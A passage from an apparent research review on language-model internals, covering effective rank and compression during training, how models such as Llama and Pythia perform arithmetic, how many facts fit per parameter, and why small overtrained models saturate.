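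The language tests show that information about grammar and meaning can be separated, but not that the model processes the two separately. To test for separate processing, the researchers trained small recurrent networks, which update an internal state over time, on 11 simple decision tasks and then intervened in them. They compared two tasks that should need different computations and checked whether disabling the part linked to one task harmed only that task. Their index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger unintended drop, with a minimum of zero. In networks with one common type of neuron, the index was 0.00 for groups of neurons, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after the flexible transformation.

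Two tasks can use almost all the same neurons and still depend on different directions. Saha and colleagues tested Pythia only at its final checkpoint, so they don't show how this separation develops during training.

### Effective rank rises and then falls

Some studies measure the shape of all the internal states together instead of examining individual circuits. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) collected the final layer's state at the last token of each of 15,000 web passages. They then calculated effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ as each independent direction's share of the variance instead of its share of the singular values. Because variances are proportional to the squares of singular values, this method would give the states in the earlier example an effective rank of about 1.3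 instead of 2.6.

Li and colleagues found three phases in the training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. During warmup, while the learning rate was still rising, the models' hidden states collapsed onto a few directions and the models produced repetitive text. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, effective rank grew two- to threefold. It fell in the "compression-seeking" phase, as variance concentrated in the strongest directions. The phases came in a similar order across model sizes, though the 7B OLMo 2 model later showed signs of further expansion and compression.

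The team also tested how closely models followed short phrases in their training text. For each word in the answer to a trivia question, they found the longest preceding phrase that also occurred in the training data and calculated how often the word followed it. The matching phrase had four tokens or fewer in 72 per cent of cases. They then measured how closely the ranking of answers by these frequencies matched the ranking by the model's probabilities.

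For Pythia models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, this agreement peaked near the end of the expansion and then stayed level or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both later phases, while accuracy on the trivia questions rose mostly during compression. Because trivia questions depend on stored facts, the models could have improved by storing more facts or retrieving them more reliably, without merging any mechanisms. These results therefore do not establish a move from memorised phrases to general rules.

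### What the weakest directions still carry

Li and colleagues removed the strongest directions, or kept only those, to test whether they were enough to answer SciQ questions. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25 per cent right.

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
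| OLMo 2 1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

The ten directions with the most variance had almost no effect on accuracy, while the many lower-variance ones were essential. The researchers conclude that a measure should use the whole spectrum, as effective rank does. But effective rank weights directions according to their variance, which was a poor guide to their usefulness in this test.

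Effective rank can fall a lot even if a model keeps every heuristic. If ten directions each hold 9 per cent of the variance and a thousand others share the remaining 10 per cent equally, the effective rank is about 22. If the combined share of the thousand weak directions shrinks to 5 per cent, the effective rank falls to about 15, although all 1,010 directions are still in use.

Li and colleagues also reproduced the three phases in a simple linear model, where the last phase looks more like packing than sharing. The model sorts inputs into classes, some much more common than others, and has fewer dimensions than classes. It first separates the common classes, then becomes more confident about them. By the time it learns the rare classes, it has no unused dimensions, so it encodes them mainly along directions that are already strong, and effective rank falls. The compression phase disappeared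 when all classes were equally common or the model had enough dimensions. Because the classes follow no general rule, the toy model cannot show sharing, but it shows that compression can occur without sharing.

In an experiment on fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B checkpoints, Li and colleagues report that effective rank rose with more pretraining. This also doesn't fit a simple pattern of late compression.

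### The path that OLMo 2 1B did not follow

Conklin and colleagues measure compression by asking what a model's states reveal about the text before and after a given point. Let X be the preceding text, Z the internal state and Y the text that follows. Mutual information, written I, is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The information-bottleneck theory says that a good representation should minimise

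I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z)

The first term, complexity, is the information kept about the input. The second, expressivity, is the information about what comes next, and β sets how much it counts. In the ideal case, everything kept about the input helps with prediction, and the two terms are equal. Optimality is the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), so a value near 1 means that little of the information kept about the input is unnecessary for prediction. The researchers note that the line where the terms are equal is generally looser than the true theoretical limit, so a model may be unable to reach that line on some data.

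Estimating these quantities for whole documents is impractical because most long passages occur only once, so the team labels each state by the current token or a phrase of up to four tokens. It scales every state to the same length, compares it with 100 random directions, and assigns it partly to each one, with more weight on the directions it most resembles. The states carry a lot of information about the label if those with the same label cluster around a few directions while all the states together cover many.

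On 10,000 samples of web text, OLMo 2 7B followed the path the theory predicts. Expressivity rose first, then complexity fell as the loss began to level off. The 32B model did much the same. The 1B model completed the first phase, but then oscillated and moved slowly away from the line. Its states also held more information about individual tokens and less about their context than the larger models' states did.

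The paper's additional runs make the pattern more interesting when set beside the ratios of tokens to parameters.

| Model | Tokens per parameter at the end | Path late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | 210 | Compresses as predicted |
| OLMo 2 7B | 560 | Compresses and approaches the line |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4,000 | Oscillates and drifts away from the line |
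| SmolLM2 1.7B | 6,500 | Some compression, but does not approach the line |

The least heavily trained model had not yet begun to compress, and the two with the highest ratios of tokens to parameters did not get close to the line. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity. They argue that Pythia 1.4B may have succeeded because it saw only 7.5 per cent as much text as OLMo 2 1B. On this account, overtraining helps compression up to a point, beyond which a small model has seen more data than it can compress.

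A comparison of five models from three families can't establish such a turning point, since their data and training recipes also differ. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that increasing the pressure on a model's capacity keeps making its representations more economical. The extra token-level information in OLMo 2 1B might come from many narrow rules tied to particular words. It could also mean that a small model is worse at combining words in context, whatever kind of rules it uses.

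### Why compressed states don't reveal the mechanism

A model's states can be compressed even if its parameters store a long list of separate rules. Suppose one model predicts *April* after *March* by using a general successor operation, and another looks up the answer in a table. If both end in a state that contains only "the next word is *April*", they are equally compressed by the information-bottleneck measure. The general operation might even need to keep more information for longer, since it has to retain the fact that March is in the list of months while it advances the position. The information-bottleneck measure applies to the states a model produces on a given input, not to the information stored in its weights, which is what capacity in bits per parameter measures.

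Across 47 models, Conklin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between optimality and average performance on six benchmarks. This doesn't settle whether models learn shared mechanisms or pack heuristics more densely, because either better-organised tables or more general procedures could raise a model's scores.

Learning-rate decay is another possible cause of the timing. Pythia's developers lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, and Li and colleagues list a linear decay for OLMo 2. Smaller updates late in training reduce random movement in the parameters, which could compress the states without any new mechanism. Decay can't be the whole explanation if OLMo 2 1B followed the family's schedule, because it did not compress as the larger models did. The equations for the linear toy model also use a fixed learning rate, so compression doesn't seem to require decay. But neither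 study compared otherwise identical runs with and without decay.

Researchers could test this directly with the OLMo 2 1B checkpoints by transplanting the position of *March* into a number prompt at 21, 300 and 4,000 tokens per parameter, using only lists that the model continues correctly at all three points. If the transplant worked only at the later checkpoints, that would be evidence of a move towards sharing. Arithmetic is a more promising subject for such a test because sharing would save far more storage there.

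## Do heavily trained models do arithmetic by an algorithm or by many heuristics?

Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, adds numbers with a few thousand neurons that each follow a narrow rule. Many of these rules fit together into something close to an algorithm, and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, uses the same neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism in a heavily overtrained model. But a shortage of capacity probably didn't cause it, because a model of this size could store every sum that researchers have tested in a table that takes up very little of its capacity.

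### What a table of sums would cost

Two numbers from 0 to 99 can be paired in 10,000 ways, and their sum has 199 possible values. Specifying one answer takes about 7.6 bits, so storing all of them takes about 76,000 bits, or about 21,000 parameters if each parameter stores 3.6 bits. Adding a digit to both numbers multiplies the number of pairs by 100.

| Largest number | Sums | Parameters for a table | Share of SmolLM2-135M | Share of Llama 3 8B |
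|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10 thousand | 21 thousand | 0.02% | 0.0003% |
| 999 | 1 million | 3 million | 2% | 0.04% |
| 9,999 | 100 million | 400 million | 3 times its size | 5% |
| 99,999 | 10 billion | 49 billion | 360 times its size | 6 times its size |

A model that treated a + b and b + a as the same problem would need half as much. The method taught in schools needs far less because it adds one pair of digits at a time, with or without a carry. That makes 200 cases, which take under 900 bits to store and cover numbers of any length, plus whatever it takes to move from one digit to the next.

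Capacity pressure could therefore matter from about four digits in the smallest models and about five in an 8B model. At five digits, the training text would also have too few examples for a model to memorize the table. Llama 3's tokenizer splits numbers into pieces of up to three digits, so a five-digit sum with its answer takes at least eight tokens. Showing the model all ten billion sums a hundred times each would take at least 8 trillion tokens, more than half of its training text. A model that adds five-digit numbers reliably must therefore use rules of some kind, even if it has enough capacity to store the table.

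### Thousands of neurons with narrow rules

A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes an activation from the model's internal state, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the state.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues' *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examined these neurons in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. The prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", covered all four basic operations with numbers up to 300. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. The model could still answer correctly with only 200 neurons, about 1.5 per cent, kept in each of those layers.

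The team then recorded how active each of these neurons was for every pair of numbers. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to numbers with a particular remainder (such as 2 when divided by 5), to a pattern of digits, or to two identical numbers. To test whether a neuron followed a rule that covers, say, 500 sums, the researchers found the 500 sums on which the neuron had the strongest effect. If at least 60 per cent of these were sums the rule covers, they counted the neuron as following the rule. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

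That percentage probably overstates how well the rules describe the neurons. The list of rules includes ranges of several lengths at many positions and remainders for 11 divisors, so some neurons would match a rule by chance. The researchers also had no independent way to check which matches were right, and they set the 60 per cent threshold after estimating the errors by hand.

The evidence from disabling neurons is stronger. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, more than it fell on other prompts. In another test, they disabled neurons from several of the rules that applied to each prompt, one prompt at a time. This lowered accuracy much more than disabling as many neurons from rules that didn't apply.

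The model finds an answer by combining rules. For example, a neuron for results between 150 and 160 and a neuron for results ending in 8 together pick out 158. A few dozen such rules can cover thousands of sums, which makes them more general than a table. But they don't seem to save space on sums this small. The 3,200 neurons for addition contain about 39 million parameters, while a table of all sums of numbers up to 300 would need about 230,000. The comparison is rough because the same neurons also process other text.

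### How the rules develop in Pythia 6.9B

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia 6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which they considered its arithmetic good, to the end of training at step 143,000. Neurons gradually acquired the rules they follow in the finished model. At each checkpoint, the neurons that already had their final rule accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the rule-following neurons' total contribution to performance. Disabling 25 relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint.

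On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate, algorithmic mechanism is unlikely. Their results do suggest that the model never switched from one set of components to another. But disabling the neurons would also break an algorithm they were part of, so this test can't show whether the heuristics are independent of one another.

The run also stops too early to show the effects of heavy overtraining. It goes from about 7 to 43 tokens per parameter, and even the finished model got only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right.

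### Numbers as positions on several circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and found that nine quantities describe the internal state for a number a well:

state(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

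C is a matrix fitted to the model. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, where its position repeats every T steps. On the circle for T = 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a position, and on the circle for T = 2, all even numbers do. The remaining term, a itself, lies on a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so the researchers call the structure a generalised helix.

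"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models it covers add by rotation, as one adds hours on a clock. Each number is represented as a helix, which combines positions on several circles with a straight-line term. To add 27 and 58, the model starts at 7 on the ten-step circle and moves 8 steps to reach 5. On the hundred-step circle, it reaches 85. The straight-line term distinguishes 85 from 185, which has the same position on every circle. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer.

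To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the internal state at that number. Inserting the true state for the right number raised the right answer's score by 8.34. The nine-term helix raised it by 7.21, the nine directions in which the states vary most by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix for the sum also described the states at the last position well, at some layers better than the 27 directions in which those states vary most.

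GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 46 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 28 per cent. An error of 10 leaves the positions on the circles for 2, 5 and 10 unchanged. We wouldn't expect this pattern from a table of unrelated answers. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common in sums that need a carry, so the researchers looked for the cause in the last stage, where the model turns the helix into an answer.

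One step of the proposed algorithm is missing. Combining two rotations requires products of the original cosines and sines:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use identities like this one, but they could not find where the models compute the products. The evidence is also weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, the most heavily trained of the three. The helix fits its representations of individual numbers well but its representations of sums less well. They think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, possibly because its MLP design is different. If so, longer training would not explain the difference.

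They also have a tentative explanation for why models use circles. If GPT-J added numbers using only its straight-line direction, small errors of position would leave it with under 20 per cent of answers right for sums up to 100, but it gets over 80 per cent right. On that view, models use circles to improve precision rather than to save storage.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from describing the same neurons at different levels. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the study of calendar questions in Llama 3.1 8B, found one neuron that responds to sums of an even and an odd number and another that responds to sums of two even numbers. Nikankin and colleagues would classify each as a heuristic about remainders. But together the two neurons set the position of the answer on the circle for T = 2. Disabling them made the model give more probability to neighbouring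 numbers with the wrong parity.

Other circles work the same way. Each neuron for T = 5 adds an arrow in the plane of that circle, with a length that depends on how active the neuron is, and the sum of the arrows points to the right remainder. This coordination is hard to reconcile with a bag of unrelated rules. The missing step may be explained by Llama's MLP layers, where each neuron multiplies two readings of the internal state. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons studied took one reading from the starting month, day or hour and the other from the number of steps to add. Multiplying the two could supply the kind of products the trigonometric identity needs. For plain sums, though, all 28 neurons mixed both numbers in both readings, so how the model gets those products remains an open question.

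The accounts differ on how much of the arithmetic the circles explain. Neurons for ranges such as 150 to 180 don't fit neatly on circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, though they may help to form larger ones. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar division of labour, with MLP layers mainly estimating the size of the answer and attention layers mainly working out its remainders. Combining a rough size with exact remainders is a general procedure, even if the parts that carry it out are narrow and imperfect.

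*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) instead reports separate circuits for different digit positions. A circuit for the last digit works whatever the other digits are, so it is more general than a rule that applies only to one range of answers. A complete method for addition would also need some way to handle carries.

There is less evidence that models learn a general procedure for multiplication. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng and colleagues found that models learn the first and last digits of a product before the middle ones. In 47 × 86, the last digit of the product depends only on 7 and 6, and the first depends mostly on 4 and 8, but the middle digits depend on all four. Early in training, the models learned shortcuts that use few digits, and they later added more complicated ones. The researchers conclude that the models did not learn the multiplication algorithm.

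### One addition mechanism for sums and calendars

The reuse of addition for calendar questions is better evidence of shared mechanisms than any result on sums alone. *Arithmetic in the Wild* identified, separately for each task, which neurons in layer 18 write to the part of the internal state that holds the answer. It found 28 for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the month and weekday neurons, and all but one of the hour neurons, were also among the 28 for addition.

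Switching off those 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, cut accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead lowered it to 86 per cent. Most of that smaller drop came from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons that represent a number's size.

When Llama answered a calendar question with the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, moving the relevant part of its state into an addition prompt still produced the right sum in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases the shared addition had worked, but the model had failed to convert the sum (30 in the October example) into a month. The researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to steer the answers by moving the state around them, so the circles are probably only part of the mechanism.

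Other evidence suggests that arithmetic tasks share parts. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found an average overlap of 54 per cent between the sets of important neurons for two operations, compared with under 1 per cent for random sets of that size. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a circuit in the same model for adding three numbers. Two of the circuit's five heads for moving information are ones that Nikankin and colleagues found copying the first and second numbers in all four operations. Those heads only move numbers, so their reuse doesn't show that the calculations are the same.

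*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, whose researchers worked on the calendar study, attributes the reuse to limited capacity. The study did not test this by comparing Llama with a model under less pressure to save capacity. The explanation is doubtful because tables for every month, weekday and hour question in the study would take only about 6,600 bits in total, or fewer than 2,000 parameters in a model with 8 billion.

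A shortage of examples is a more plausible reason. Ordinary text must contain many more sums than questions about what month comes sixteen months after August. A model that can already add only needs to learn how to turn months into numbers and back, which takes fewer examples than learning every combination. If scarce examples are the reason, the model would share the mechanism even with unlimited capacity. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B sharpened the circles already present in layer 18, which offers some support for the idea that new tasks build on existing arithmetic.

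### Comparing models by tokens per parameter

The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied differ widely in how long they were trained. The table gives their accuracy on numbers up to 300. The ratios for GPT-J and Llama 3 70B are based on assumed training token counts: about 400 billion for GPT-J, and the same 15 trillion for Llama 3 70B as for the 8B model.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
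|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 43 | 30% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-J | 66 | 23% | 9% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 210 | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,900 | 97% | 96% | 84% |

The researchers found rule-following neurons in all four models and no sign that an algorithm replaces them in models trained on more tokens per parameter. The two Llama models make the closest comparison because they have similar designs and training data. The 8B model was trained on nine times as many tokens per parameter as the 70B model, yet its results were closer to the 70B model's than to those of the other two models. This is weak evidence against a large change in method between 210 and 1,900 tokens per parameter, because the models also differ in size and a broad classification of neurons could miss a change in how neurons interact.

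We can't infer a model's method from its accuracy either. Pythia 6.9B got 77 per cent of additions right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, which used smaller numbers and a prompt telling the model to output only a number.

None of these studies trains the same model at several token-to-parameter ratios and compares its arithmetic, and they provide little evidence about the small models that are overtrained most. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, but they fine-tuned it on arithmetic first, so its mechanism may result more from the fine-tuning than from limited capacity.

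The detailed studies also tested numbers only up to about the length at which capacity could start to matter. Both Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only numbers and answers that fit in a single token, which in Llama 3 means up to three digits. Their findings may not carry over to longer numbers. GPT-J seems to represent even three-digit numbers in a different part of its internal space from two-digit ones. A model that reads a number as several tokens also has to pass carries between them, and both teams expect that models that read one digit at a time may use other methods.

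Four-digit addition in a model of about a billion parameters would be a much better test, because a table of answers would take up a large share of the model's capacity. Researchers could use the OLMo 2 1B checkpoints that *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* used to see whether the model's rules for addition become more general during training. They would first need to check that the model can add four-digit numbers.

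## What does a small model leave out when it runs short of capacity?

A small model that runs short of capacity leaves out facts that appear too rarely to justify storing them. It can keep lowering its loss by learning common material better, without merging its heuristics or packing them more densely. In experiments with invented facts, the frequency cut-off is often sharp, and a fact below it can stay unlearned even after thousands of appearances. Models also miss some simple procedures, though it is less clear that limited storage is the reason.

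### How many facts fit in a parameter?

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on short biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and the employer's city. All of these except the employer's city are random, so a model can't work one out from another and has to store each one.

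A person's university, for example, is one of 300, so it takes log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits to specify. If a trained model gives the right university a probability of one half, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has stored the other 7.2. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the stored bits for all the people, including the information about which names exist, and divide by the number of parameters. The parameter count includes the embeddings, except those for tokens that never occur in the biographies.

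When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. A million biographies contain about 55 million bits, so a model of about 30 million parameters can learn nearly all of them. Architecture made little difference at 1,000 appearances, and even models without MLP layers came close to 2 bits per parameter.

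Models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter of random strings, but reproducing a random string only requires continuing it from the exact tokens that came before. A useful fact has to be available from wording the model hasn't seen. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote 50 sentence templates for each biographical attribute and shuffled the sentences, so a biography almost never appeared twice in the same words. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models could use nearly everything they had stored, although those at the edge of their capacity lost about a sixth of their accuracy.

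Models that saw one fixed text per person stored slightly fewer bits than models that saw varied wording, so the variation doesn't explain the lower figure. Earlier work by the same researchers had also found that models trained on fixed texts could answer almost no questions after fine-tuning. Part of the gap may come from the length of training, since the models in the random-string experiments saw small datasets tens of thousands of times. The count for biographies also leaves out everything a model has to store about English sentences.

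### Rare facts among other text

Real training text mixes useful facts with a lot of other material. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by drawing seven-eighths of the training tokens from junk biographies of 100 million other people, so many that most never appeared in training. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for those facts was a twentieth of what it had been without the junk. With 300 appearances it was a third of the junk-free level, and with 1,000 it was about three-quarters.

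The junk seems to slow learning. It is unlikely to be taking up space, because a model gains nothing from storing people who won't appear again. Putting a special token before each useful biography reduced the loss of capacity from twentyfold to twofold when each of those biographies appeared 100 times, although the token contains no facts. Repeated junk about only 1,000 people did no harm.

Ordinary web text can keep a small model from memorising facts even after very long training. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mixture of web pages and 320,000 invented biographies. When biographies made up 10 to 25 per cent of the tokens, the model recalled almost none of the facts after 32 billion tokens. Above 30 per cent, recall improved steadily. The team then extended the run with 20 per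 cent biographies to 512 billion tokens, about 7,300 per parameter. Recall was still close to zero, although each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

The model had ample room for the biographies. If they hold as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's, they total about 18 million bits, while a model of this size could store about 140 million at 2 bits per parameter. The small share of useful text doesn't explain the failure either. In the junk experiment, useful facts made up only 12.5 per cent of the text, yet the models had recovered most of their capacity by the time each fact had appeared 1,000 times. The most likely difference is that web text is full of patterns worth storing, while the junk consisted of biographies of people who never reappear.

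### When is a fact worth storing?

Gu and colleagues compare the problem to packing a knapsack. An ideal model of fixed capacity would fill it with whatever lowers the average loss most per bit. A fact is then worth storing if

f·s > b·v

where f is how often the fact comes up per token of text, s is the number of bits it saves each time, b is the storage it takes, and v is how much one more bit of storage would lower the average loss on everything else.

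DeepMind's loss law gives a rough value for v. In a model with N parameters, one more parameter lowers the loss by αA/N^(α+1), which is 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ bits per token when N is 100 million. A birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's data is one of 67,200 possible dates, so storing it takes 16 bits, or eight parameters at 2 bits each. Those eight parameters would lower the loss by 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ bits per token if the model used them for other text.

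If the date comes up once in 100 million tokens, storing it saves 16/10⁸ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ bits per token, about five times as much as the alternative. If it comes up once in a billion tokens, storing it saves only 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ bits per token, and the model does better without it. The two options save the same amount when the date comes up once in about 530 million tokens. For larger models, this break-even frequency is much lower.

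| Parameters | Break-even frequency | Appearances at 20 tokens per parameter | Appearances at 2,000 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Once in 530 million tokens | 4 | 380 |
| 1 billion | Once in 11.5 billion tokens | 2 | 170 |
| 10 billion | Once in 250 billion tokens | 1 | 80 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, a fact at the break-even frequency has appeared only a few times, so a compute-optimal model doesn't learn it even if it has spare capacity. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the fact has appeared more than 100 times in training for the two smaller models, and what they keep starts to depend on their capacity. Longer training can make up for a lack of exposure, but it doesn't lower the break-even frequency.

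These figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. For a model with 70 million parameters, the calculated break-even point is one appearance in about 450 million tokens of the mixture. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, recall began to improve only when each biography appeared about four times as often, once in 110 to 130 million tokens. Embedding tables take up much of a model this small, which could explain part of the difference.

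The predicted effect of model size fits the data better. If the loss on web text falls with model size as M^(−α), the break-even frequency should fall as M^(−(α+1)). Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies in 100 groups, some far more frequent than others, and looked for the group at which accuracy dropped below 80 per cent. They measured an exponent of 1.15, compared with the predicted 1.28. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer, rather than the predicted 19 times. Released models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families show a similar trend on trivia questions, with frequency estimated from Wikipedia page views, although the slope varies between families.

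The strongest evidence that a small model fails to learn facts below a certain frequency comes from an experiment that removed some of the facts from the training data. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers kept only 56 per cent of the biographies but left their total share of the training text unchanged, each one appeared more often and accuracy rose to 40 per cent. When they kept 62.5 per cent, accuracy was again near zero. This points to a cut-off because, if the facts had only been competing for capacity, the slightly larger set should have made recall only slightly worse.

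A small model could leave out rare facts because it learns them very slowly, even if the omission looks like a deliberate choice about what to store. As the share of biographies fell below 40 per cent, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew much faster than the biographies became rarer. At 25 per cent, it was more than twice what even an exponential curve predicted. Facts below the cut-off might therefore be learnable with an enormous amount of training, but the model would still lack them after any run a developer could afford.

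### Do procedures keep improving after facts level off?

Small models trained for a long time might keep getting better at procedures after they stop learning new facts, because a widely used rule can reduce the training loss more per bit of storage than a rare fact can.

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) compared factual questions with code, their stand-in for reasoning. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and measured the loss on the correct answers. At a fixed budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on fewer tokens than the best model for general text, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more.

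Their usual training mixture contained about three times as much factual text as code, which could have caused the difference. To check, the researchers varied the shares at the smallest compute budget. Increasing the share of text relevant to a skill increased the best model size for that skill, but with equal shares, the best size was still larger for factual questions than for code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress, as one would expect if code depends more on reusable rules. But code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, and its fixed syntax makes many of its tokens easy to predict. The factual tests are imperfect too, since they include SQuAD, which gives the model a passage containing the answer to each question.

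The results imply that training a small model past the overall compute optimum should improve its coding more than its factual recall. But Roberts and colleagues varied the balance of parameters and tokens at a fixed compute budget, and did not track how one model changed with further training after its factual recall had levelled off.

Evidence from single runs is mixed. In the larger Pythia models, trivia accuracy rose mostly late in training, so recall hadn't clearly levelled off. OLMo 2 1B still couldn't retrieve the right label by class after 4,000 tokens per parameter, although the 7B model learned to do so after far less text. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026), a personal experiment with a GPT-2-style model, found that overtraining gave little or no benefit on an evaluation after instruction fine-tuning, but the evaluation didn't separate facts from procedures.

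Gu and colleagues also found a cut-off for learning a procedure. In a collection of mathematics pages, they replaced those that mention slopes with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. The coordinates ran from 0 to 99, which gives 99 million possible questions, too many for a small model to store as a table. Accuracy on new questions again jumped from near zero once the model was large enough or the collection made up enough of the training text.

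A small model can lack a general rule even when the rule would take far less space than the answers it produces, because the model first has to find the rule and may need frequent examples to do so. Limited storage therefore explains a missing rule less well than it explains a missing isolated fact. To test this directly, researchers could train one small model until its recall levels off for facts of every frequency, then check whether its accuracy on new slope questions keeps rising with further training.

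### Small models that get worse

Some small models lose performance late in training, which researchers call saturation. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on text from the models' training collection. For models of up to 410 million parameters, the loss rose towards the end of training. Their final checkpoints were on average 8 per cent worse than a scaling law fitted to larger models predicted, while their best earlier checkpoints were about 4 per cent worse. For Pythia 160M, which finished at about 1,900 tokens per parameter, scores on standard tests also fell.

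| Test of Pythia 160M | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| StoryCloze, choosing a story's ending | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| SciQ, science questions | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 46.5% | 43.2% |

The researchers trace the decline to the output layer. A model's final state is a list of D numbers, and the model scores each of the V tokens in its vocabulary by comparing that state with the token's own list of D numbers. Suppose D is 1 and three tokens have the numbers −1, 0 and 1. A positive state favours the last token and a negative state favours the first, so the middle one can never be the single most likely. If D is 2, the tokens can sit around a circle, and any of them can be the most likely if the state points at it. But its neighbours still get similar scores, so the model can't produce every combination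 of probabilities. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck, after softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities.

To test how much the limit matters, Godey and colleagues froze several trained models and gave each a new output layer with a restricted number of independent dimensions. Predictions became noticeably worse below about 1,000 dimensions, whatever the model's size. In the small Pythia models, the output layer's strength became more evenly spread over its dimensions during training, then abruptly concentrated in a few. This concentration roughly coincided with the rise in loss. Godey and colleagues suspect that the directions that dominate afterwards reflect how common each token is. If they are right, saturation could harm rare words most, but they did not test this.

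The bottleneck may not restrict predictions very much. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely*, prove that even a random output layer can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens, and these probabilities matter most for answering a question.

The output layer might still interfere with learning. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, point out that training calculates a correction for each of the V scores, then passes these corrections back to the rest of the network through only D dimensions. In five model families, this step removed 95 to 99 per cent of the correction's size. The loss matters less than its size suggests, because the missing part consists of changes to the scores that no adjustment of the model's final state could produce.

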